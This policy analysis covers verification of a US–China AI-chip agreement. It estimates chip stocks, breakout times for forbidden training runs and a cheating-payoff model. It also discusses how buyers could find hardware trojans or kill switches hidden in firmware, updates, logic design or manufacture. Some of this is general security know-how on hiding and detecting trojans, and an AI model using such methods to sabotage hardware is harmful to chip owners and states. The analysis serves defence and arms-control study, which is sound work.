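This is a good argument for the next few years, but national totals can mislead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China's ability to concentrate enough chips in one laboratory matters more, and says the leading American training runs at the time used about 100,000 processors. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output would equal nearly nine clusters of 100,000 H100s. Real clusters of Ascends would perform worse, and leading training runs have grown, but a government that could direct its whole supply to one project would still have a lot of computing power. Computing power also doesn't reliably predict results. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much of it for AI training as China, but that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, partly because their developers train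 them on the outputs of stronger models.

Chinese developers are also moving towards domestic chips. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's Ascend chips for more than a year and recently released software to help others use them. Alibaba will increasingly train its models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head because of the November rule, according to Hindustan Times. As training moves to Chinese hardware, keys in American chips will govern less of the work an agreement is meant to cover, even if Huawei never catches up with Nvidia.

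## Could either government break out with chips the keys do not cover?

No AI accelerator in the United States or China is covered by keys today. Even if both governments agreed to put keys on all new chips, tens of millions of H100-equivalents would remain outside the scheme and keep working for years. A government that regretted the agreement, or had never meant to keep it, could use some of those chips for forbidden training before the other side responded. Whether it could do this depends on how many chips there are and how fast they can finish a training run. Its expected gain, which would determine whether it wanted to try, is harder to quantify.

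### What is already installed

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by early 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Nvidia's expected 2026 output would bring the total to 43 million, before counting other makers' chips. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies that chipmakers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, chipmakers would add about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million.

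If the United States has kept the 72 per cent share it has taken since 2022, its stock is between 31 and 38 million. The share is probably rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures, puts the American share of new computing power at 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

China's stock is much less certain. ChinaTalk's count of April 2026 added 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese factories, about 460,000 imported legally, 452,000 smuggled and just over a million rented abroad, for a total of 2.8 million and a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating that the work Chinese AI systems do needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assuming that only a fifth of China's chips are busy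 at any moment. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fifth is a guess. If 30 per cent of the chips were busy, the same method would give 1.9 million.

Newer counts are higher. The Institute for Progress's October figure was 4.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's November figures for rented chips, about a fifth of China's supply, imply a total of roughly 6 million. Rented chips would be of little use in a breakout, since the country that hosts them could cut off access. Without them, China has between 3.6 and 4.8 million at home.

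Even that range may be too low. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. ChinaTalk's estimate errs on the high side because it did not subtract chips that had burnt out. Based on the lowest and highest figures, the United States has between six and eleven times as much computing power as China has at home.

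### Counting, converting and outliving the old chips

Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of existing data-centre chips, based on chipmakers' sales records and existing government registries. They would set a low threshold for registration, because a registry costs little and registered chips are easier to bring under inspection later. They don't think defining an AI chip would be a serious obstacle. After Washington redrew its export-control definition in October 2023, Chinese buyers largely stopped finding legal ways round it and turned to smugglers, which suggests the definition caught the right chips. Gaming cards could probably stay exempt. A good one is not much weaker than a data-centre GPU, but there are too few for anyone to buy enough for a large cluster unnoticed.

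The American half of the census would be fairly easy. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they keep careful records. The Chinese half would be harder, because some owners broke American law to get their chips or bought them from people who did. Customs data give some idea of the problem. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such comparisons can show that chips are missing from a declaration, but not which building they are in.

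Aarne and Petrie concede that nobody could prove a government has no secret data centres, especially since it could press its companies to falsify their records. They expect a census to reduce unrecorded computing power to about the level of other marginal sources, such as gaming cards. That seems optimistic for China, where, by the Institute for Progress's figures, smuggled chips alone may come to 920,000 H100-equivalents.

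Random inspections would then check that registered chips are where their owners say. They work well even when inspectors visit few of them. If a share *m* of the registered chips has gone missing, *n* random checks find at least one gap with probability

*1 − (1 − m)^n*

Suppose China registers a million chips and then moves 50,000 of them to a hidden site. A hundred random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing chip. But the checks sample only registered chips, so a government that planned to cheat would hide chips before the census.

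Retrofitting could turn some of the old chips into governed ones. New firmware would not be enough, because Nvidia could later sign a replacement without Beijing's approval. Owners would have to send chips, or whole servers, to a plant that would fit each one with a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure. Aarne and Petrie hope to recall and convert some of the stock this way. Large American cloud companies could send theirs in batches, but would lose the use of expensive machines while they waited.

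The remaining chips will wear out slowly. According to Epoch AI, a data-centre GPU probably lasts between three and six years. If the stock tripled in 2025 and more than doubled in 2026, about 85 per cent of it is less than two years old.

If work on tamper-resistant chips began in January 2027 and took the 18 months to four years that CNAS expected, then, roughly, the first chips fit for a treaty would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the last ungoverned ones would wear out between 2031 and 2036. Until the new chips arrived, factories would keep making ungoverned ones. At the current growth in sales, an agreement would have to deal with a world stock about four times its present size by mid-2028.

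After that, the old chips' share of the total would shrink quickly wherever supply was growing fast. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had keys, the old chips would make up 40 per cent of the total after one year and 16 per cent after two, even if none of them wore out. Their share would fall more slowly in China because its factories add only about a million H100-equivalents a year. Four million old chips there would still be nearly two-thirds of China's total after two years.

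### How long a forbidden run would take

Breakout time is a term from nuclear diplomacy. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted Tehran to need at least a year to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. For AI, the matching figure is the time a set of ungoverned chips needs to finish a forbidden training run:

*days = F / (N × s × u × 86,400)*

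*F* is the number of operations in the run, *N* the number of chips, *s* the number of operations each chip can do per second, and *u* the average fraction of that speed each chip achieves. A day has 86,400 seconds. With 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes about 145 days.

The 40 per cent covers two kinds of loss. Chips sit idle between jobs and after faults (ChinaTalk assumes training clusters are busy 80 per cent of the time), and a busy chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so half its rated speed is a decent result. The figure of 10^15 is roughly an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve all the times below. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes 8-bit arithmetic as now widely used for training at major laboratories.

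A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would match the one that trained Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That was the largest training run Epoch AI knew of. The computation used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest run at the end of 2026 would need about ten times as many operations.

| Ungoverned chips in the run (H100-equivalents) | 5 × 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^27 operations |
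|---|---|---|
| 50,000, about the size of Huawei's Horinger site | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 4 years |
| 700,000, the largest American site around mid-2026 | 21 days | 7 months |
| 2.4 million, China's home clusters fit for frontier training | 6 days | 60 days |
| 3.1 million, a tenth of the American stock | 5 days | 47 days |

The United States could break out far faster than China at a single site. The record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and American companies set that record. Horinger, one of the biggest sites in China, would need most of a year to repeat Grok 4's training run and could not match a current frontier run in any useful time.

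The two-month figure for China assumes that it pools almost all its chips. The 2.4 million figure is ChinaTalk's frontier-grade total minus rented chips, and that total includes clusters of little more than 2,000 chips. Aarne and Petrie are uncertain whether developers can spread one large run over many data centres. Many of the chips are also Ascends, which have a poor record in large training runs. China would therefore probably need several months, and perhaps much longer, to break out at today's frontier.

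A large run is also hard to hide in one place. The 700,000-chip American site has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, or 1.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so a secret cluster of 100,000 would need around 160 megawatts, as much as a big industrial site with its own substation. All 920,000 smuggled chips, gathered at one site, could finish a run the size of Grok 4 in 16 days, but the site would need about 1.5 gigawatts. A government that cheated would do better to spread the work over existing data centres and accept a slower run.

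Some forbidden work needs far fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that a handful of compromised devices could be enough to retrain a finished model in ways the rules prohibit, and that stealing a powerful model might take only one such device. An agreement covering such uses would have a breakout time of hours, and counting chips would do little to lengthen it.

Breakout time also depends on how strictly the treaty limits legal training, because a stricter limit keeps the chips outside the treaty dangerous for longer. Aarne and Petrie argue that governments need only control the moving frontier, since developers with more computing power will stay ahead and can build defences against whatever others do with less. If frontier runs went on growing fivefold a year, the 2.4 million chips that can match the frontier in 60 days today would need 1,500 days two years from now. If a treaty instead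 capped runs at the size of Grok 4, the old Chinese chips could break the cap in about a week, and the American ones in less than a day, until they wore out.

### When cheating pays

A government that can break out may still prefer not to. Aarne and Petrie's model of this choice has two equal powers, each of which can keep the agreement or cheat. Keeping it is worth 1 to each side. If one cheats, the other finds out and races too. With probability *p* the race ends in a catastrophe that is worth 0 to both, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over an AI system. Otherwise one side wins, which is worth *U*, and the other gets 0. The side that cheated first wins with probability *q*, and cheating pays when

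*U × (1 − p) × q > 1*

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *U* and 10 per cent for *p*. Winning would be worth between 2 and 10 times the status quo if states valued territory and resources in proportion to how much they had, and little more than the status quo if they cared only about keeping what they have. The 1.5 is a compromise between the two. The 10 per cent is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double that 5 per cent because the survey allowed for international cooperation and left out lesser disasters. With these values, an agreement holds if *q* is below 0.74.

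Quick detection keeps *q*, the cheater's chance of winning, near one half, because the other side starts racing almost at once. A long undetected breakout raises *q*. If a government thinks cheating first would give it a 0.8 chance of winning, the calculation becomes 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, which makes cheating the better choice.

The model's answers change a lot with its inputs. This is the highest *q* at which an agreement survives:

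| Value of winning (*U*) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | any |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | any |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

A side that cheats first against an equal should have at least an even chance of winning, so no agreement can hold if the limit on that chance is below 0.5.

The "any" entries correct an error in Aarne and Petrie, who write that cooperation is stable whatever the value of *q* if *p* is greater than 1/*U*. Their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*, because even a side certain to win gets only *U* × (1 − *p*), which is less than 1 when *p* is above that threshold. The two thresholds are equal only when *U* is 2. When *U* is 1.5, the printed threshold is a 67 per cent risk of catastrophe, although 33 per cent is enough. When *U* is 4, the error is dangerous, because a reader using the printed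 threshold would judge an agreement safe at a 25 per cent risk when the correct figure is 75 per cent.

Even the corrected threshold is somewhat doubtful because, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a state sure of winning could slow down and use part of its lead to work on safety. That would lower *p* and make cheating attractive again.

They also admit that governments would rather lose to a rival than die in a catastrophe, although the model values both at 0. If losing is worth 0.3, the limit on *q* falls from 0.74 to 0.68, because a government that cheats and fails then loses less.

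### Unequal rivals and doubtful evidence

The model assumes two equal powers, but the United States has far more computing power than China, with 31 million H100-equivalents against 4 million. A simple way to include the difference is to set each side's chance of winning an open race equal to its share of their combined computing power. Washington's chance is then 0.89, and racing is worth 1.20 to it, more than the agreement. Beijing's chance is 0.11, and racing is worth 0.15. If extra chips bring diminishing returns, so that the odds follow the square root of computing power, Washington's chance drops to 0.74 and racing is worth 0.99, less than the agreement. Washington's decision therefore depends on how much extra computing power improves its chance of winning, which nobody knows. The small gap between Chinese and American models favours the lower estimate of Washington's chance.

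Joining is a separate decision from staying in, because a leader that expects to win an open race doesn't need a head start. If Washington puts its chance of winning at 75 per cent, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.01, slightly more than the 1 it gets from joining, so it stays out. Aarne and Petrie say that joining could still make sense for a leader with an 80 per cent chance. That is false at their example values, but true if the risk of catastrophe is above 17 per cent or winning is worth less than about 1.39.

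A better answer to the leader's problem is for the laggard to offer concessions. At those odds, the race is worth only 0.34 to Beijing, so Beijing could concede a lot and still gain from an agreement. One worth 1.1 to Washington and 0.9 to Beijing would be better for both than the race. Freezing both chip stocks at their present sizes would be a concession of this kind.

The model also assumes that each side always finds out when the other cheats. If instead a cheat who escapes notice wins with probability 0.95 and one who is caught early faces an even race, inspectors have to catch cheating at least 47 per cent of the time to keep the cheat's average chance of winning below 0.74. If the cheat is the stronger power and would win 70 per cent of open races anyway, they have to catch it 84 per cent of the time. The stronger power, whose data centres are easier to inspect, therefore needs closer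 inspection.

False alarms could do as much damage as missed cheating. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Beijing is cheating, and then sees a sign, such as an unexplained surge in a province's electricity use, that appears in 80 per cent of cases of cheating and 10 per cent of honest ones. The chance that Beijing is cheating rises to 47 per cent. With the model's values, and 0.95 for the undetected cheat, Washington should leave the agreement once the chance passes about 35 per cent, so it would leave even though Beijing was more likely honest than not.

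Governments have options between doing nothing and leaving the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country under suspicion could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections. They also recognise that this might fail, because finding one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there are others.

### Why a good bargain may still fail

In the model, two racing powers can together expect only 1.35, while two that keep an agreement share 2. Some division of the 2 should leave both better off than racing, however unequal they are. James Fearon, a political scientist, posed the same puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that each would prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one. They have private information about their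 own strength and a motive to misrepresent it, and they cannot make binding promises about what they will do when their strength changes.

The census depends on the kind of private information Fearon described. China's domestic stock might be 3.6 million H100-equivalents or well over 4.8 million, and if Beijing means to hide chips, it gains by declaring the lower number. Washington knows this, so it would discount even an honest declaration.

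Trusting each other's promises is a harder problem, because the balance in chips is shifting. If America's share of new chips really has risen from about 60 per cent to 78, China has to consider what a much stronger United States would do with the agreement in 2030. Joint signing is meant to make promises binding in a way that ordinary treaties do not, but it binds only the chips with keys in them. While most existing chips have none, each government would have to trust the other to leave them idle.

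In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they expose it to attack. Coe and Vaynman examine this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, great-power rivalries between the world wars, and the Cold War. Often no level of inspection satisfied both conditions.

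AI chips could be an easier case than warships or missiles. A governed chip could report that it had kept a rule without revealing what it was computing, and Aarne and Petrie hope that such reports would ease the trade-off. An ungoverned chip can't do this, so someone has to inspect it in person. A full register of China's accelerators would give Washington the address of every large data centre, which would help it choose targets in a war. It would also show which institutions had bought smuggled chips. The trade-off is therefore worst in the first years of an agreement, when most chips are old and ungoverned and the two governments have the least experience of whether the other keeps its word.

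Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that any arms control arrangement around superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because breakout would be too easy and a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. The breakout times above give his argument some support, at least for the United States.

But besides a short breakout, his conclusion also requires that winning be worth a great deal and that the race be fairly safe. A government that values victory at 3 and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent would have reason to break every agreement in the table, however good the inspectors. One that values it at 1.5 and fears a one-in-three chance of catastrophe would keep the agreement even if cheating guaranteed victory. American officials who speak of an arms race seem closer to the first view, and a serious accident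 could move them towards the second. Aarne and Petrie similarly reply that governments which think the risk is small will not be negotiating in the first place.

Agreeing about the danger would not be enough either, because each government also has to believe that the other agrees. In the model, each government gets a payoff of 0.68 if both race from the start, but a government that keeps the rules while its rival cheats gets 0.34 if the rival then has a 0.75 chance of winning. A government that would keep the agreement with a partner it trusted will therefore race if it expects the partner to race.

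## Can a buyer find a hidden kill switch in an imported chip?

Beijing would hesitate to rely on American accelerators if it thought Washington could secretly stop them, and Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese-made guarantee processor in its own data centres. Engineers have a good chance of finding a kill switch in firmware if they have the source code, a fair chance of finding one that a factory added to some of the chips, and little chance of finding one that the designers put into every chip.

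A kill switch needs a trigger, such as a date or a secret message, and an effect, such as cutting the power. The chip works normally until the trigger arrives, so the buyer won't find the switch through ordinary use. If the switch is a hidden change to the circuits, engineers call it a hardware trojan. How the buyer can look for the switch depends on where it is.

| Where a switch could hide | What the buyer needs to look for it | What can stay invisible |
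|---|---|---|
| Firmware on the chip at delivery | The source code, and a way to rebuild exactly the same file from it | A deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake |
| A later update | The source code of every update, and the power to hold it back | Anything the maker has not written yet |
| The chip's logic design | The design files, and tools to trace them through to the final layout | A trigger that no test happens to set off |
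| Physical manufacture | The design files or a trusted reference chip, and an electron microscope | Changes that leave the layout looking the same, and altered chips that nobody examined |

### Matching firmware to its source code

Firmware reaches the customer as machine code, which people can read only slowly, so reviewers ask for the source code. They then have to check that the maker built the firmware from that source. The standard method is a reproducible build, in which the reviewers compile the source with the same tools and settings as the maker. If their file matches the maker's exactly, they have read the right code. Harmless details, such as a time or folder name recorded by the compiler, often make the files differ, so the maker has to remove these variations first.

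With an Nvidia GPU, the reviewers could in principle also confirm that a particular chip was running the code they had read. The GPU's attestation report contains hashes of its firmware, which they could compare with the hashes from their own build.

Britain spent about a decade trying to do this with Huawei's telephone network equipment. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, ultimately decided what they examined. From 2014 an oversight board of officials, telecoms companies and a senior Huawei executive published a report each year.

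The centre first tried to match source code to Huawei's products in 2011. It failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had sent only the code for features that British operators had bought. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), Huawei promised complete code in December 2016, and the centre had matched one product by the end of 2018 and eight builds by the end of 2019. Huawei then committed to making every official release for British networks reproducible from December 2020, but the NCSC doubted that this would last because Huawei was still treating each match as a special project for Britain.

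Huawei was not the only company that struggled with reproducible builds. A 2020 post on a cryptography mailing list, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, argued that makers of operating systems and firmware seldom achieve them. Any chipmaker that joined a signing scheme would probably need years to prepare its code.

The centre's engineers reported many flaws but no hidden switch. In 2019 they found weak cryptography, default passwords, memory errors that outsiders could exploit, and other basic faults. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had planted the flaws. The Board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term, and warned that an attacker who knew about the flaws and could access the equipment might be able to make a network stop working correctly. A buyer searching for a secret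 kill switch may therefore find ordinary bugs that could have the same effect, and whoever wrote them could plausibly call them accidents.

Reviewing source code can miss a backdoor even when the firmware matches the source exactly. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that a doctored compiler can insert a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean, so reviewers also have to trust their tools. On Nvidia's GPUs, the first code to run is in read-only memory that is part of the silicon, so rebuilding the firmware file reveals nothing about it.

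A company that hands over its code for review may have to wait for full details of the flaws found. In Britain, the centre normally told Huawei, the NCSC and the network operators about a flaw at the same time. If the flaw was of national significance, it could delay giving Huawei the full details while Britain protected itself, as it did in 2019. Chinese reviewers of Nvidia's firmware could treat Nvidia the same way, which would make Washington more reluctant to show them the code.

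### The update that nobody has written yet

A buyer who has checked every line of a chip's current firmware still can't know what a later update will contain. Updates are a good place for a kill switch because the maker can ship a clean product and add the switch only when it wants to use it.

Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, investigated this risk in the summer of 2025. It took a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL into a disused mine, where no mobile signal could interfere, and examined how they communicated. Only the Yutong could receive updates over the air, and its mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or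 make it unusable.

The testers found a route that could carry a kill switch, but they did not find a switch. Ruter reported no evidence that Yutong had tried to control a bus, according to Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*. News coverage blurred the difference. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) criticised a German outlet for claiming the test had shown that China could completely stop 850 buses in Norway.

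Yutong called remote control "technically impossible" and said that its updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. That is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the power supply. Okdiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* reports that Ruter showed Yutong the results before publishing them, and that the company's comments did not change the main technical findings. Both accounts could be partly right, because Yutong may limit its updates to harmless functions today while the connection allows more. A buyer therefore has to judge the connection by everything it could be used to do.

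The test also suggested a remedy. According to Okdiario, the bus had only one link between the outside world and its critical functions, so the operator could block that link or hold each update for inspection. Ruter promised firewalls and stricter purchasing rules (Fortune (2025)). Removing the SIM card would also disable legitimate repairs. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, argue that adding or removing one SIM card does not solve the security problem. Tjomsland, an academic, wrote as a member of the test project.

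Norway's transport ministry has since treated the matter as one of dependence. In August 2026 it proposed security guidance for public bus buyers and an exemption from the zero-emission rule where security required it, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). The exemption would let a county buy a diesel bus from a trusted country instead of an electric one from China. The Danish transport company Movia pointed out that Western electric vehicles with online software have the same weakness, and a Danish review found no documented security gap specific to Chinese buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*.

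An owner of Nvidia GPUs is in a stronger position than Ruter was because he can decline an update, but he rarely has the source code needed to inspect it.

Inspecting updates properly takes a lot of work. In 2019 Huawei's fix for a critical flaw in its broadband equipment added a command that switched off the product's backup protections. The Oversight Board put this down to carelessness, but a saboteur would have good reason to hide a switch in an urgent repair. The same year the centre had to analyse five versions of one Huawei 5G base station, because the four British operators were not running the same software. Huawei said the versions came from a global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of that, so the centre could not rely on analysis from other countries.

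### A switch in the logic design

Chip designers use a specialised programming language to describe what a circuit should do. Software translates the description into logic gates and then into a layout that fixes the position of every transistor and wire. The factory makes the chip from this layout. A buyer with all these files could read the description, check that each translation preserved it, and look for circuits with no obvious purpose. But chipmakers guard the files closely, and an accelerator also contains circuit blocks that the maker licensed from other companies.

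Without the files, the buyer can only run the chip and watch what it does. Suppose one particular 64-bit number triggers a trojan. There are 2^64 such numbers, about 18 billion billion, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. No computer could try every value of a trigger twice as long. The H20 timer alleged by Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, would be much cruder. It would cut the power after 500 hours, so a buyer could find it by running a few chips for longer than that. The same test would not find a trojan triggered by a message.

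*COVERT* (2026) offers a statistical method for testing off-the-shelf processors. The method stimulates a wide range of events inside the processor to try to activate a hidden circuit. This should work better against a circuit triggered by an unusual combination of ordinary events than against one triggered by a long secret number.

AI tools are likely to make the review of code and circuits cheaper, especially for firmware, because reviewers with source code have a text to read. The same tools can also help someone hide a trojan. In 2022 Jeyavijayan Rajendran and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to attack existing methods of detecting trojans. Another group used machine learning to insert trojans automatically, in order to train detectors. A chipmaker hiding a trojan has an advantage because it can run the best available detector on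 its own design and revise the trojan until the detector misses it, while the buyer sees only the final version.

### A change made in the factory

A factory could also alter a sound design during manufacture. The chip would then differ from its design files, so the buyer could compare the two. Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues tested how well this comparison works in a 2023 study, described in Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

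Thorben Moos, a member of the team, had designed several chips during his doctorate, so the researchers had both the finished chips and the original files. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the files, which produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and file. The other researchers did not know what he had changed or where. They stripped the chips down, took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, and had an algorithm compare each standard cell, a small ready-made circuit, with the corresponding spot in the altered files.

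The algorithm found 37 of the 40 changes. It missed none on the chips from the 90, 65 and 40 nanometre manufacturing generations and three on the 28 nanometre chip, where features are smallest and a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. It also flagged about 500 untouched cells out of more than 1.5 million, or about one in 3,000.

The result is encouraging for small chips but hard to extend to AI accelerators, which have much finer features than 28 nanometres. The inspected area was only about two square millimetres, and an 800-square-millimetre die is 400 times as large. If such a die had, say, 300 million standard cells, the same error rate would produce 100,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to check each one. The researchers point out that better microscopes and cleaner rooms would help. The two governments could also make the guarantee processor on a 40-nanometre line,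 where the comparison missed nothing, if such a chip were fast enough for the work.

Some changes don't show up in this kind of image. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Wayne Burleson and three colleagues left every transistor and wire in place and changed only the doping, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves. This weakened a random number generator, but its output still passed the usual tests. An attacker who could predict those numbers might be able to work out a chip's secret keys and forge its reports. A year later, another group showed that an electron microscope can reveal doping changes with extra effort, so inspectors can find them if they know to look.

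*A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016) describes a different method, in which Dennis Sylvester and colleagues added one tiny component that responds to a rare pattern of electrical activity. The component fits into spare space on the chip. Tests are unlikely to produce the pattern because engineers normally test chips as digital machines that handle ones and zeros.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) continues this research by examining how far an attacker could exploit the libraries of standard cells that designers use to build chips. This matters for the Bochum method, which depends on telling cells apart by their appearance.

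Most of these inspections destroy the chip. The American hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has proposed a non-destructive one that photographs a chip through its back in infrared light, which passes through silicon. A buyer could use it on every unit, but the images are too coarse to show single transistors in a modern chip, so it would mainly force a saboteur to keep his changes small. A buyer without design files can also take one chip apart to check that it is clean, and compare the power use and timing of other chips with it. This works only if he has a clean chip to start from, and normal variation between chips can hide small trojans.

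### How many chips to take apart

Because detailed examination is slow and destructive, inspectors would examine a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest one finished device in 1,000. If inspectors choose chips at random with probability *p*, and a saboteur has altered *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

With *p* at 0.001 and 1,000 altered chips, this gives 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. (The formula gives the chance that the inspectors pick at least one altered chip, though Aarne and Petrie's footnote labels it as the chance that they pick none.) The calculation assumes that the inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. The last column of the table gives the result if they recognise only seven in ten.

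| Altered chips | Chance of discovery if every examination succeeds | If seven in ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 10% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 97% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100 altered chips, inspectors would have to examine about 3 per cent of production. Examining a chip destroys it, so they would destroy nearly 30,000 in a delivery of a million accelerators.

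Sampling seems better suited to finding kill switches than most other kinds of sabotage, because a switch that would hurt a country has to be in many chips. To be able to stop 10% of one million accelerators, a saboteur would have to alter 100,000 of them, and a one-in-1,000 sample would include about 100 altered chips. Sampling offers little protection against attacks that need only a few altered chips. A spy may need only one to steal an AI model, and a few that occasionally miscalculate might be enough to spoil a training run.

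Aarne and Petrie propose measures that would make small batches harder to exploit. Guarantee processors from each production line would go to randomly chosen sites, where someone other than the manufacturer would test them. Each customer would get a random mixture of devices, so that a saboteur could not steer an altered batch to one country. Inspectors from each bloc would watch the factory, and its machines might require an inspector's authorisation to make any other design. These measures help less if companies in the supply chain collude, a danger that America's National Institute of Standards and Technology analysed in an October 2025 white paper.

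Sampling more chips helps only when some chips differ from the others. If the designers put the switch into every chip, every sample contains it, and the inspectors have to recognise it. Comparing the chip with the design files will not help, because the switch is in the files too. An examination that misses the switch in one chip will probably miss it in a thousand for the same reason.

Even a perfect inspection would miss a switch that arrives in a future update, because the inspected chips don't yet contain it. Sampling therefore can't address the two routes that best suit a chipmaker working with its own government, a flaw in the common design and a later update. It is best suited to detecting tampering by a foreign agent in a factory, who can reach only some of the chips.

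### What a second signature adds

Joint signing deals with updates, because Chinese reviewers could refuse to sign one until they had rebuilt it from source and understood every change. Ruter wanted this kind of control over its buses. A government would have more leverage than a bus operator or the British centre. In 2020 the hardware for six of the centre's nine requests arrived late, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), and the centre could only complain. A government with a veto could withhold its signature until the maker delivered.

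The reviews would need many more engineers than Britain employed. The centre aimed to evaluate each product at least once every two years, whereas joint signing would require a decision on every update. Ten accelerator families, each updated every three months, would need 40 reviews a year, about the same as the 42 products the centre evaluated in 2019 with fewer than 40 staff. But by then it had matched only eight builds to their source code. With three months for each update, and less for an urgent patch, reviewers would probably have to check mainly the changed lines and trust their earlier work on the rest.

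Inspectors would also have to start again whenever the hardware changed. After Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, the company began replacing American components, and the centre found that it needed to analyse more hardware to give the same confidence in the new products. In July 2020, after Washington tightened its rules, the NCSC warned that the changes would weaken the assurance it could give, and the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. Ten years of inspection had given the centre detailed knowledge of Huawei's software, but that knowledge lost much of its value once trade restrictions changed the parts inside the equipment. The government has since closed the Oversight Board, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. A new generation of accelerators every year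 or two would cause similar trouble even without sanctions.

A valid signature on a file does not show that the chip's hardware is free of trojans. The chip checks signatures using circuits that the buyer has not been able to verify, and a trojan in those circuits could accept a file that Beijing had never signed. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting a processor from each side in the enclosure. This would protect the signature check but not the accelerator next to it, which would still come from one country's designers.

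Beijing could choose where to rely on a jointly signed chip. Reviewing updates may be enough protection for a commercial data centre, which would lose money if it lost its accelerators but could rent others. For an electricity grid or an army, Beijing would probably still prefer a slower Chinese chip if doubts about the silicon remained. Washington would presumably reason the same way about a Chinese-made processor in its military data centres.

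## How did arms control let rivals trust each other's monitoring equipment?

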